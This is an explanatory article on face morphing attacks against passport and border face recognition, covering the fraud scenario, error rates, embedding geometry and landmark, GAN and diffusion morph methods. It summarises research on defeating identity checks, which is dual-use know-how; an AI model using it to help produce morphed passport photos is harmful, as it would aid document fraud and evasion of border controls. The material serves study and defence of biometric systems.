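# Face morphing attacks on biometric identity checks

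## Face checks and the morphed passport photo

A face morph is a single photo that blends the faces of two people, or more rarely several, so that it looks like each of them. If a passport office accepts a morph, two people can travel on one passport. A border officer sees a fair likeness of either person, and face recognition software accepts both. Ngan and Grother (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) call such a passport a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, because the state issued it with a genuine chip and only the photo is wrong.

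The fraud needs two people, whose faces are combined in the morph. The accomplice, who is entitled to a passport, applies for one with the morph. The second user, typically someone wanted by the police, then travels on that passport under the accomplice's name. An unmanipulated photo of one person is called a bona fide photo.

### From the applicant's photo to the gate

In many countries the applicant supplies the passport photo. In the United States, according to Ngan's *Updates on Face Morphing* (2024), the applicant mails in a two-inch-square print, the passport office scans it, a member of staff examines it, and the office issues the passport. Applicants in most European countries also bring their own print, according to *Morphing Attack Potential* (2022). Some authorities take a digital file instead, and a few, including Norway and Sweden, photograph the applicant in the office, a form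 of trusted capture.

The photo is printed on the passport's data page and stored on its chip. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that writes passport specifications, chose the face as the main biometric for passports in resolutions of 2002 and 2003. The chip stores data in numbered groups. According to *Morph Passports and Border Control* (Busch, 2020), the first group repeats the printed details, the second holds the mandatory face image, which takes up about 12 kilobytes, and further groups have room for fingerprints and irises.

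ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2015) explains that the passport chip stores an ordinary picture because each manufacturer's software converts a face to its own private format, which other products cannot read, while every product can work from a picture. Each country therefore runs its own software on the photo and decides how strict to be, so a morph that gets through at one border may fail at the next.

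When a state issues a passport, it digitally signs the chip's contents with a secret key, and any border authority can check the signature with the matching public key. ICAO's *Basics of ePassport Cryptography* explains that verification fails if even one character on the chip is changed. A successful check confirms that the state issued the data and that no one has changed it since, but it can't show whether the photo was altered before the state signed it.

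At an automated gate, the traveller puts the passport on a reader and looks into a camera. ICAO's *Annex 9* (2025), which sets out the body's rules on moving people and goods through airports, defines such a gate as one that authenticates the document, establishes that the passenger is its rightful holder, queries border records and decides whether the passenger may cross. The second task is face verification, in which software compares the live photo with the one stored on the passport's chip and decides whether they show the same person. This is a one-to-one comparison, unlike the search of a whole database that police might run on an unknown face.

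Opening an account online involves much the same comparison. The customer photographs an identity document with a phone and takes a selfie, and the provider's software compares the two faces. This setting is less secure, though, because the customer controls the camera and no officer is present. If the provider uses only a picture of the document and never reads the chip, it also can't check the chip's signature, and Ngan and Grother warn that fraudsters can then use a morph on a fake document.

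### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Face verification software uses a neural network to turn each face into an embedding, a list of numbers, instead of comparing the photos pixel by pixel. One common type of network produces 512 numbers per face (Busch 2026, *EINSTEIN Project*). Developers train the network on many photos of many people until photos of the same person give similar lists, even when the light, the camera or the haircut has changed. The software then calculates a similarity score, which measures how close the two lists are. If the score is above a fixed value, the match threshold, the software declares that the photos show the same person.

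Photos of the same person vary, and different people can resemble each other, so no threshold gets every case right. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between photos of different people that the software wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between photos of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

Take an invented gate and ten comparisons. Five travellers present their own passports and score 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.62 and 0.46; the last has aged and grown a beard. Five others present a stranger's passport and score 0.03, 0.12, 0.21, 0.35 and 0.52. The error rates depend on where the operator puts the threshold:

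| Match threshold | Honest travellers rejected (FNMR) | Strangers accepted (FMR) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.7 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Real systems do far better than this, but they face the same trade-off. A stricter gate lets fewer strangers through but turns away more honest people. Operators usually choose the FMR they will accept and set the threshold to match. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing public test of recognition and detection software, sets the threshold at one false match in 10,000 comparisons.

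*Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks* (Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example with a commercial product. At its default threshold of 0.5, the product has an FMR of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand. Photos of the two people in a morph scored 0.75, 0.79, 0.87 and 0.94 against it. The software therefore accepted both people as a match for the morph, even though they apparently scored only 0.03 when compared directly with each other.

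That FMR of one in a thousand did not indicate the second user's chance of matching, because testers measure the FMR by comparing strangers with bona fide photos, and a morph is made partly from the second user's own face. For morphs, researchers use the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of morphs that match both contributing people at a given threshold.

### One passport, two travellers

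In the standard scenario, an accomplice with no criminal record applies under a real name with real citizenship papers, and only the photo is a morph. Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, name two conditions for the fraud to succeed. The photo must have no visible flaws and look enough like the accomplice that the official who takes the application suspects nothing. It must also match both the accomplice and the other person in the morph when recognition software compares it with their live faces.

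People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces, as Ferrara and Franco point out, and the official has to do it from a print that typically measures 3.5 by 4.5 centimetres. If the official accepts the photo, the office issues a passport that is, in Ferrara and Franco's words, "perfectly regular". The deception happened during the application and nobody altered the document afterwards, so inspecting the paper or the chip for forgery does not reveal it.

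Later the second user takes the passport to an automated gate. The signature is valid because the state signed this photo, and the live face scores above the match threshold. ICAO recommends that gates also query Interpol's database of lost and stolen travel documents, but the accomplice has not reported the passport missing. The search of border records uses the accomplice's name and finds a clean record, so the gate opens. *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (2020) points out that the log records the accomplice's details and leaves no trace of the second user. Ngan and Grother expect much the same outcome at a staffed desk, where the officer notices the resemblance and probably waves the traveller through.

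ICAO also describes a three-way comparison between the traveller's face, the photo on the chip and the issuing state's database. This is a good way to catch a passport that someone has tampered with, but it can miss a morphed photo. If the database holds the photo from the same application, it holds the same morph, and all three match.

A country also cannot protect itself entirely by reforming its own passport office. Even if it photographs every applicant itself, it still has to admit travellers with foreign passports. Ngan counts as exposed both the organisations that accept photos from applicants and those that have to process documents from countries that do.

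A morphed photo undermines the rule that each person has their own passport. Annex 9 requires states to issue "a separate passport to each person, regardless of age", and Busch sums up ICAO's principle as "One individual - one passport". A passport office that accepts a morph has formally obeyed the rule, since it issued one passport to one applicant, but the face image no longer links the document to a single holder. ICAO reasoned that a name is not enough to tie a person to a passport, and that only a bodily characteristic, attached in a tamper-proof way, can do so. A morphed photo can be attached just as securely, but it ties the passport to two people.

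### Where the idea came from

Image morphing dates from the 1980s, and Scherhag and colleagues name film as its best-known use. Specialists thought of using it against biometric systems well before anyone tried it in public. *Face Morphing Attacks*, by Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues, traces the idea to a 2004 conference talk by Matthew Lewis and Philip Statham. A 2009 draft from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, listed morphed facial images among the vulnerabilities of biometric systems.

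*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014), by three researchers at the University of Bologna, was the first demonstration of the attack. Its abstract is a short story in which a wanted criminal sees an advertisement for cheap flights, remembers that he would be arrested if he used his passport, and calls a good friend to look for a solution. Scherhag and colleagues credit the paper as the first thorough investigation of how commercial face recognition systems respond to morphs. Research on countermeasures started only afterwards, and Busch dates the message "Brussels - we have a problem!" to December 2015.

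### Other ways to fool a face check

Several other frauds get the wrong person past a face check, and newspapers tend to confuse them. They differ in which image someone falsifies and when.

The simplest attack on a face check uses no falsified image. A person travels on the genuine passport of someone who looks similar. The photo is bona fide and shows only the rightful holder, so the attempt depends on natural resemblance. ICAO calls such a traveller an imposter, "a person who impersonates the rightful holder of a genuine travel document". The second user of a morphed passport also fits that definition, but their own features are in the photo.

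Another old fraud is to replace the printed photo in someone else's passport. ISO's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025) calls this image substitution and notes that it leaves the image on the chip unchanged. A gate that reads the chip will therefore compare the traveller's face with the original holder's.

A face swap is technically closer to a morph, since it also combines pictures of two people. The software replaces one person's face with another's in a photo or video. The result is meant to pass for the person whose face was inserted, while a morph has to pass for both people.

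In a presentation attack, someone deceives the camera by wearing a mask or holding up a print or screen showing another person's face. ISO puts heavy make-up in the same category, because it alters the face before the camera takes the picture. In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared video into the software as if it were live, which is mainly a worry for online checks. Both attacks falsify the live image used in the comparison. With a morphed passport, the false image is the one in the passport. The second user stands at the gate with a bare face, so a test for masks or screens finds nothing.

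Presentation attacks and morphing attacks can overlap. Busch and colleagues raise the case of an applicant who wears a well-made mask of a morphed face to a passport office that takes its own photos. The method makes this a presentation attack, and it does not quite fit ISO's definition of a morphing attack, which requires someone to submit a manipulated image. But the office stores a photo that resembles two people, and the passport then works like any other morphed passport. Offices that take their own photos therefore still have to look out for masks.

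### How to read a detector's error rates

A morph detector is software that sorts photos into morphs and bona fide photos. Some detectors examine only the suspect photo, and others compare it with a second photo from a trusted source. Both types produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold that separates the two groups. The detector can then err by passing a morph as bona fide or by flagging a bona fide photo as a morph.

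The missed-morph rate, or MACER (morphing attack classification error rate), is the share of morphs that the detector classifies as bona fide. The false-alarm rate, or BSCER (bona fide sample classification error rate), is the share of bona fide photos that it classifies as morphs. If the operator requires stronger evidence before the detector flags a photo, the false-alarm rate falls and the missed-morph rate rises.

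Both rates matter because morphs are presumably rare. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications, ten of them with morphs, and uses a detector with a MACER of 20% and a BSCER of 1%. The detector catches eight morphs, misses two, and flags about 100 honest applicants, so roughly 12 of every 13 alarms are false. Staff have to review every alarm, so Ngan and Grother suggest that a passport agency set the threshold by the number of cases its reviewers can handle in a day. NIST ranks detectors at a BSCER of 0.3%, which would mean about 30 false alarms in this office.

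Many research papers instead report a single number, the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the missed-morph rate and the false-alarm rate are the same. The 0.5 row in the table of gate errors shows the equivalent for face verification, an EER of 20%. A low EER suggests that a detector separates morphs from genuine photos well on the test set, but it is a poor guide to daily use because hardly any office would run a detector at that threshold. With an EER of 5%, for example, the office would investigate about 500 honest applicants to find nine or ten morphs.

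The names of the two rates changed in 2025. Older work calls the missed-morph rate APCER and the false-alarm rate BPCER, terms borrowed from presentation attack testing (the P stands for "presentation"). ISO's standard on morphs, published in August 2025, uses MACER and BSCER. NIST had replaced BPCER with BSCER in its reports that June to match the final draft. Some sources mix the old and new terms, as Ngan's 2024 slides do by pairing MACER with BPCER. The ISO standard also defines the morphing attack potential (MAP), a table of how often morphs match both people over several attempts and several recognition systems.

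## Why one photo can match two people

Recognition software accepts a morph for both people because of how it compares faces. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow. The software scales every arrow to the same length, so only the direction describes the face. The similarity of two faces is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Two copies of one photo have arrows that point the same way and score 1, while arrows at right angles score 0. This measure is common in published research, though commercial products may report scores on their own scales.

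### Halfway between two faces

Suppose the embeddings of two people lie 80 degrees apart. Their similarity is cos 80° = 0.17, so software with a match threshold of 0.35 correctly treats them as different people. A photo whose embedding points halfway between them lies 40 degrees from each and scores cos 40° = 0.77 with both. At a threshold of 0.35, the software accepts anything within about 70 degrees, so this photo matches both people with about 30 degrees to spare.

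The embedding halfway between two people's embeddings is their sum, rescaled to the usual length. If the people are θ degrees apart, its score with each of them is √((1 + cos θ)/2), which equals cos(θ/2). *Worst-Case Morphs* (Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis, 2021) calls a photo with this embedding a "worst-case morph" because no other photo can score higher with both people. If two people are 80 degrees apart, for example, a photo less than 40 degrees from one must be more than 40 degrees from the other.

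Photos of real strangers usually lie a little further apart than in this example. In *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification*, Andrews, Tanay and Griffin (2019) measured the angles between photos in three publicly available recognition networks. Photos of different people lay about 90 degrees apart, and photos of the same person about 40 to 60 degrees apart. An ideal morph of two typical strangers would therefore lie about 45 degrees from each, which is within the range for two photos of the same person.

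The embeddings of two strangers are usually about 90 degrees apart because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are between 85 and 95 degrees apart about 95% of the time, and faces spread almost as evenly as random directions do. Operators set the match threshold by how often strangers match, so it ends up near the low end of this narrow range. Half the angle between two strangers is therefore far below the threshold. Andrews and colleagues found that this was true for all three networks with the threshold set at an FMR of 0.1%.

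### Why real morphs fall short of the midpoint

An ideal morph's embedding is halfway between those of two particular photos, but the gate compares it with the traveller's live face, which is older and in different light. If these changes move the live embedding in a direction unrelated to the other person in the morph, the traveller's score against the morph is their score against their own bona fide photo multiplied by cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two photos' embeddings. This is a fair simplification because embeddings have so many dimensions.

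For the pair 80 degrees apart, the factor is 0.77. A traveller who would score 0.60 against their own photo scores 0.46 against the morph, which is still above the gate's threshold of 0.35. A traveller who has aged more and would score 0.42 against their own photo scores 0.32 against the morph, so the gate rejects them, although it would have accepted them with a bona fide photo.

Andrews and colleagues measured this loss on real faces without making any morphs. They paired people at random, calculated the midpoint of each pair, and compared it with different photos of the same two people at an FMR of 0.1%. With posed, frontal photos, about 95% of these ideal morphs matched both people. With photos from the web, where pose, lighting and age vary a lot, only about 40% did.

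Real morphs do worse still, because the embedding of the finished image lands near the midpoint, not on it. The same study also tested landmark morphs, which are made by aligning two faces point by point and averaging their pixels. On the posed photos, 37%, 44% and 66% of them matched both people on the three networks, against about 95% for the ideal. The researchers also searched 2.8 million genuine photos for a natural substitute, choosing the one closest to both people. That photo matched both in fewer than 9% of cases.

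Each recognition system also arranges faces in its own way, so the midpoint for one product is not the midpoint for another. Kelly and colleagues tested this with pairs of faces with neutral expressions, on three systems:

| Type of morph | System the researchers could inspect | First unseen system | Second unseen system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical worst case | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images approximating the worst case | 100% | 34% | 48% |
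| Landmark morphs | 97% | 63% | 85% |

The percentages are MMPMR, the share of morphs that match both people. The theoretical row uses the exact midpoint for each system, without an image. The approximations were perfect on the system they targeted but worse than ordinary landmark morphs on the other two. Countries choose their own software, so keeping secret which product runs at a gate probably offers some protection. It can't offer much, though, because landmark morphs require no knowledge of the software and still matched both people in most cases.

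*Face Re-morphing* (2026), which proposes a way to detect morphs, still starts from the approximation that a morph's embedding lies in the region between those of its two contributors.

### What a stricter threshold would cost

Raising the threshold enough to stop morphs would also reject honest travellers. For the pair 80 degrees apart, suppose the second user's live photo is very close to their photo in the morph, at 20 degrees. It scores about 0.72 against an ideal morph. A threshold just above 0.72 would stop the morph but reject every honest traveller whose face now lies more than 44 degrees from their passport photo. Many photos of the same person are that far apart, and passports are often valid for ten years.

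Measurements by Andrews and colleagues show the same trade-off. For one of their networks, a stricter threshold had the following effect:

| FMR | Genuine comparisons rejected | Landmark morphs matching both people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 30% | 15% |
| 0.001% | 47% | 4% |

To cut the share of morphs accepted to 4%, the operator would have to turn away nearly half of the honest users. A modern gate would turn away fewer, because the genuine comparisons in this table used web photos, which vary far more than passport and gate photos do, and the networks date from before 2020. But any system that has to tolerate ageing has the same trade-off, because the tolerance that lets it accept a face that has changed since the passport photo also helps a morph match.

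### How to count successful morphs

MMPMR is simple when there is one live photo per person, but automated gates take several pictures of each traveller, so testers have to decide how many of them must match. In the usual version of MMPMR, one successful attempt for each person is enough. The stricter version, the fully mated morph presentation match rate (FMMPMR), counts a morph as successful only if every attempt by both people succeeds. A morph that matches each person on one frame out of ten therefore counts as a success under the usual MMPMR but not under FMMPMR.

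Neither measure covers a traveller who doesn't know which recognition system the gate uses. In 2022, *Morphing Attack Potential* proposed the MAP table, which ISO later adopted. Each cell gives the share of morphs that match both people in at least *r* attempts on at least *c* recognition systems.

Take an invented test with five morphs, two recognition systems and three attempts per person. To keep it simple, the two people in a morph always get the same number of matches:

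| Morph | Matches on system X | Matches on system Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| C | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| D | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| E | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

These results fill the MAP table:

| Successful attempts per person | At least one system | Both systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 80% | 60% |
| At least 2 | 60% | 40% |
| All 3 | 40% | 20% |

The top left cell counts morphs A to D, which each fooled at least one system at least once. Only A fooled both systems every time, so the bottom right cell is 20%. Moving down a column shows how reliably the morphs work (robustness), and moving right shows how well they carry over to other systems (generality). For system X alone, MMPMR is 80% and FMMPMR is 40%.

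The systems counted in a column of the table can differ from morph to morph. "At least one system" can mean X for one morph and Y for another, so MAP describes how dangerous a set of morphs is, not how weak a given product is. To assess one product, a tester can run it alone, which gives a table with a single column. ISO also warns that the evaluation "is not a security evaluation". A morph with a high score might still fail if a passport official notices something odd about the photo.

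### The 2022 test and a figure that went astray

The first real MAP test used 5,748 morphs made from photos of 150 people, with ten simulated gate images of each person. *Morphing Attack Potential* tested the morphs on four open recognition models, leaving out commercial products to avoid revealing weaknesses in working gates. It set each model's threshold at a false match rate of 0.1%. Of the morphs, 39.6% fooled at least one model at least once, 1.3% fooled all four at least once, and practically none fooled all four on every attempt.

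The trade news site Biometric Update reported much higher figures in *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization, datasets*. It described a test in which 85% of morphs fooled at least one system on one image and more than a quarter fooled all four on every image. Those numbers match a table labelled "Example" in the slides for *Morphing Attack Potential*, which has 85% in one corner and 28% in the other. The paper's own illustration of this kind uses artificial data, so the 85% was apparently not a measured result.

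The measured figures understate the danger. At the chosen threshold, three of the four models rejected between 27% and 31% of genuine comparisons, while guidelines from Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommend less than 5%. Software that fails to recognise so many honest travellers also fails to recognise many second users of a morphed photo.

Morphs succeeded far more often in a later test with better software. *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial products that rank among the top performers in NIST's tests, again at an FMR of 0.1%. Seven sets of landmark morphs, made from photos of 200 real people, were compared with one further photo of each person. Depending on the set, 70% to 96% of the morphs fooled all three products, and a new generative method reached 99%. With computer-generated faces, 56% to 74% of landmark morphs fooled all three. Morphs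 had only one chance per person in this test, compared with ten in the 2022 test, so the number of attempts cannot explain the rise from 1.3% to at least 70%. The photos and the number of systems also differed, but better software probably explains much of the rise.

### More accurate software, hardly less vulnerable

A NIST chart compares how well recognition algorithms recognise honest travellers and reject morphs. Each dot is one algorithm. The horizontal axis shows the FNMR on ordinary photos and the vertical axis shows the MMPMR, with every threshold set to NIST's usual FMR of 0.0001. An ideal algorithm would sit in the bottom left corner, where both rates are lowest. Most of the algorithms come from NIST's general test of face verification, and their developers did not necessarily design them with morphs in mind. Some come from a separate track for software meant to resist morphing.

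Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, picked out several of the dots:

| Algorithm | Honest travellers rejected (FNMR) | Morphs matching both people (MMPMR) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybercore (Japan) | under 1% | 24% |
| A general-purpose algorithm | 1.2% | 39% |
| Tinkoff (Russia) | 2.4% | 11% |
| A "morph-resistant" algorithm | 11.2% | 4.8% |

The morph-resistant algorithm rejected most morphs, but a gate that used it would also turn away about one honest traveller in nine. An ordinary algorithm with a badly chosen threshold could produce similar results. Rejecting more morphs doesn't always mean turning away more honest travellers, though, because Cybercore's algorithm did better than the general-purpose one on both measures in the table. Andrews and colleagues had noticed the same thing on a smaller scale, when three networks with similar accuracy on ordinary photos differed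 widely in how many landmark morphs they accepted.

NIST found in 2020 that the more accurate an algorithm is in general, the more likely it is to accept a morph, according to Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem*. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports on graphs Ngan presented in May 2026 for five leading developers, Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. Their miss rates on ordinary photos had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

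Busch's explanation is that the software most tolerant of changes in a person's face is also the most tolerant of a morph. By the rule of thumb from earlier in this section, the factor for two people 90 degrees apart is 0.71. With a threshold of 0.35, a traveller whose aged face scores 0.45 against their own photo scores 0.32 against the morph, and the gate rejects them. If better software raises the first score to 0.70, the second rises to 0.50 and the gate accepts the morph.

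In principle, an operator could instead use the improvement to raise the threshold. Once nearly all honest travellers score far above it, a higher threshold will reject few of them, and some morphs will fail. NIST's chart does not show how far the threshold could rise, because it holds the FMR at 0.0001 for every algorithm, so any gain appears as a lower FNMR.

Annalisa Franco, of the University of Bologna, was less pessimistic about recognition software than some others at the May workshop. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports that she presented early research using MAP in which recognition systems were getting better at dealing with morphs, although the morphs were improving too. NIST's graphs are better evidence of the trend because they follow the same developers over seven years.

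### Would telling twins apart solve the problem?

At the same workshop, Ngan suggested that if developers concentrate on "the twins problem", then "the morphing problem may naturally go away". The geometry partly supports this. Identical twins have nearly the same face, so their embeddings lie very close together. To tell them apart while still recognising each of them, software would have to accept only embeddings very close to each person's own. A morph of two strangers, about 45 degrees from both, would fall far outside that range.

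Nobody seems close to building an algorithm that reliably tells twins apart. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) tested algorithms on 5,938 photos of 698 pairs of twins, with the threshold set at a false match rate of 0.0001 for the general population. Five of the most accurate algorithms wrongly matched more than 99% of identical twins, and between 78% and 85% of fraternal twins of the same sex. A few algorithms did reject identical twins, but they also failed to match photos of the same person. The researchers judged that raising the threshold enough to separate twins would push the false non-match rate to "operationally useless levels".

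Hanaoka and colleagues found that algorithms which had improved on ordinary police photos had not improved on same-sex twins, the same pattern that NIST sees with morphs. NIST's 2025 slides on mismatches between twins and siblings include a pair that newer Idemia and Paravision algorithms still accept as one person. Fewer than one in two million comparisons between strangers would score as high as that pair. Busch (2025), in *Challenges for Face Recognition*, puts identical twins at about 0.75% of newborns in the United States, so developers have reason to work on the problem whether or not it also helps with morphs.

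Hanaoka and colleagues propose telling twins apart by features that genes do not determine, such as pores and other fine skin texture, and mention a 2004 patent for an algorithm that could do this. They consider 120 pixels between the eyes enough, but note that many networks shrink or heavily compress their input and lose the detail. If the small image on a passport chip loses it too, a gate could not use skin texture against twins or morphs. Grother (2025), in *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, lists telling twins apart and detecting morphs as separate benchmarks, so a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other until someone tests the same software on both.

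Stopping morphs should demand less of the software than telling twins apart. It only has to recognise one person reliably within an angle well below 45 degrees. Andrews and colleagues recommend training networks to do this by pulling photos of the same person closer together than is needed to tell that person from strangers. They argue that pushing strangers further apart does not help, because the midpoint between two people at right angles is 45 degrees from each, however well the software separates them. But a network trained too hard to pull photos together tends to overfit, learning the faces in its training set and doing worse on new ones.

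## How morphs are made, from blended pixels to generative models

A morph's embedding must be close to the midpoint between those of two people, and the photo must still look like an ordinary portrait. Morphing methods differ mainly in what they blend. Landmark morphs average the pixels of two photos, while generative morphs blend two lists of numbers that represent the photos and use a neural network to turn the result into a new picture. In early comparisons, landmark morphs fooled software more often, although they had more visible flaws. In several tests since 2023, generative morphs have come close to or matched their success rate.

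### Averaging pixels

For a landmark morph, software finds corresponding points on two faces, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, shifts both photos until the points coincide, and averages the colours. The shift matters because averaging two pixels combines how bright they are, not where the features are. Take an invented row of seven pixels that crosses the dark line of a jaw, where 200 is bright skin and 20 is the line:

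| Row of pixels | Brightness |
| --- | --- |
| Person A | 200, 200, 20, 200, 200, 200, 200 |
| Person B | 200, 200, 200, 200, 20, 200, 200 |
| Plain average | 200, 200, 110, 200, 110, 200, 200 |
| One jaw, halfway between | 200, 200, 200, 20, 200, 200, 200 |

The plain average has two faint jawlines, an effect called ghosting. If the software first moves both jawlines to the fourth pixel, the average has a single dark line, as in the last row.

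Landmark methods can align two faces only where there are landmarks. In *On the Generation of Face Morphs by Inversion of Optimal Morph Embeddings*, Otroshi Shahreza, Colbois and Marcel (2025) found that early landmark morphs have ghosting at the boundary of the face, where nothing lines up. In *StableMorph*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) found shadows around the hair, ears and neck when landmark methods blend the whole head. Some landmark methods blend only the face and keep one person's hair and head outline. This avoids ghosting in the hair, but forensic tools can detect the replaced pixels, and such images still showed double irises and blurred nostrils on close inspection.

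Landmark morphs preserve identity well because each feature is an average of two real ones. In *MIPGAN*, Zhang, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) tested two sets of landmark morphs on a commercial system from Cognitec, and every morph in the stronger set matched both people it combined. After they printed and scanned the morphs and compressed them to 15 kilobytes, roughly what a passport chip holds, 98% still matched both people.

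### Blending codes instead

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image, while the other network learns to distinguish those images from real photos. After training, the generator can turn almost any typical code into a convincing face. An additional network, the encoder, estimates the code that would reproduce a given photo.

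The simplest way to blend two faces in this latent space is linear interpolation:

z = (1 − α)z₁ + αz₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two people's codes, and α is the share of the second. An α of 0 gives the first person's code, 1 gives the second person's, and 0.5 gives the point halfway between them. Suppose one number in the code were the position of the jawline, with a 3 for person A and a 5 for person B. The halfway code would have a 4, and the generator would produce one sharp jawline at the fourth pixel, as in the last row of the table. Real codes hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few correspond neatly to one feature, but the principle is the same.

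The image is plausible because the generator produces one picture from one code instead of mixing two finished pictures. It has been trained to produce faces from codes throughout the region where the codes of the two originals lie. Codes that are close together give similar images, so a point between two faces usually gives an intermediate face. This works less well for unusual faces. Grimmer and Busch (2024) note in *LADIMO* that GANs often produce unnatural skin when a code lies far from the average face in the training photos.

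Some methods follow an arc instead of a straight line. Two arrows of length 1 at right angles have a straight-line midpoint of length 0.71, and a model trained on codes of one typical length may handle such a short one badly. Spherical interpolation keeps the length constant:

z = [sin((1 − α)θ) · z₁ + sin(αθ) · z₂] / sin θ

where θ is the angle between the two codes. When the codes are face embeddings and α is 0.5, the formula gives exactly the midpoint that Kelly and colleagues called the worst-case morph.

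### Why the first GAN morphs were weaker

The earliest GAN morphs, from 2018, measured 64 by 64 pixels. According to Zhang and colleagues, ICAO's standard requires at least 90 pixels between the eyes alone, so most commercial systems would have rejected these images for poor quality.

Better generators soon removed that obstacle. For *Can GAN Generated Morphs Threaten Face Recognition Systems Equally as Landmark Based Morphs?* (2020), Venkatesh, Zhang and colleagues made 2,500 morphs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and tested them on a commercial product and on ArcFace, an openly available recognition network. The same group later reported that only about half of the morphs succeeded. *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) used photos from three public collections and three open networks, and concluded that simple GAN morphs were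 not yet a significant threat. *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?* (2022) compared two kinds of landmark morph with two kinds of GAN morph. The GAN morphs looked better, but the landmark morphs fooled the software more often.

An image generated from a code halfway between those of two photos resembles both photos overall, in hair, lighting, colouring and expression as well as in the face. Recognition software ignores most of these similarities. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues point out that a code halfway between two others is not guaranteed to be halfway in identity. They interpolated between codes in one GAN and tested the images on two recognition networks. With a compact type of code, only 4% and 10% of the morphs matched both people on the two networks. With a more flexible code that reproduces the original photos more closely, 60% and 68% did.

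### Correcting the blend with recognition software

Zhang and colleagues addressed this weakness with MIPGAN, which starts from the halfway code and then adjusts it using feedback from ArcFace. The adjustment reduces a combined error. One part of it is the average shortfall in similarity:

identity error = [(1 − s₁) + (1 − s₂)] / 2

where s₁ and s₂ are the morph's similarities to the two people. This alone is not enough. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 give an error of 0.4, and so do 0.6 and 0.6, but at a match threshold of 0.5 only the latter morph matches both people. MIPGAN therefore also penalises the gap between s₁ and s₂. Further terms keep the picture free of blur and close in structure to both photos.

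The test used photos of 140 people from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge (FRGC), a public research collection, and 2,500 morphs of each type. The figures are MMPMR at an FMR of 0.1%. The table shows the slightly stronger of two MIPGAN versions, which had similar results.

| Recognition system | Stronger landmark set | Earlier GAN morphs | MIPGAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitec (commercial) | 100% | 64.7% | 94.4% |
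| Neurotechnology (commercial) | 99.5% | 55.1% | 63.2% |
| ArcFace (open) | 99.7% | 72.8% | 94.5% |
| VGGFace2 (open) | 87.6% | 64.9% | 79.6% |
| LCNN-29 (open) | 97.2% | 85.1% | 95.7% |

MIPGAN morphs did better than the earlier GAN morphs on all five systems, and on four of them they also beat the weaker landmark set, which is not in the table. The ArcFace figure is not independent evidence, because the method used ArcFace for its feedback. The two commercial products are a fairer test. Cognitec's accepted nearly as many MIPGAN morphs as landmark morphs, while Neurotechnology's accepted only slightly more MIPGAN morphs than earlier GAN morphs. The correction made the morphs more similar to both people as measured by ArcFace, but this improvement carried over much better to Cognitec's product than to Neurotechnology's.

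GAN morphs have few double edges but show other traces. *MorDIFF* (Damer, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes streaks typical of GAN faces. Grimmer and Busch found the skin too smooth, which they attribute to information lost when the encoder converts a photo into a code. Kabbani and colleagues described the images as washed out and grainy.

### Diffusion autoencoders

Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to photos in many small steps and teaching the network to undo each one. The trained model can then turn pure noise into a new image. Diffusion models reproduce photos more faithfully than GANs, but the noise they start from has no useful meaning, so blending the noise alone gives little control over the face.

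A diffusion autoencoder describes a photo with two codes. One is compact and holds the general content, such as the features of the face, and the other is a noise pattern that holds the fine detail. MorDIFF blends each code across photos of two people, then decodes the result into a single photo.

Damer and colleagues made 1,000 morphs from the Face Research Lab London set (FRLL), which contains studio photos of 102 people, and tested them on four open recognition networks. At an FMR of 0.1%, between 94.8% and 96.8% of the MorDIFF morphs matched both people, depending on the network. The range was 84.5% to 90.0% for the better MIPGAN version and 98.4% to 98.8% for the best of three landmark sets. MorDIFF closed most of the gap between MIPGAN and the landmark morphs, and the streaks had almost disappeared from its sample images.

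MorDIFF's advantage over GANs was much smaller on other photos. When Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues repeated the comparison on FRGC, MorDIFF scored 74.8% on one network and 76.8% on another, while MIPGAN scored 73.2% and 75.8%. The FRGC comparison photos were apparently harder to match.

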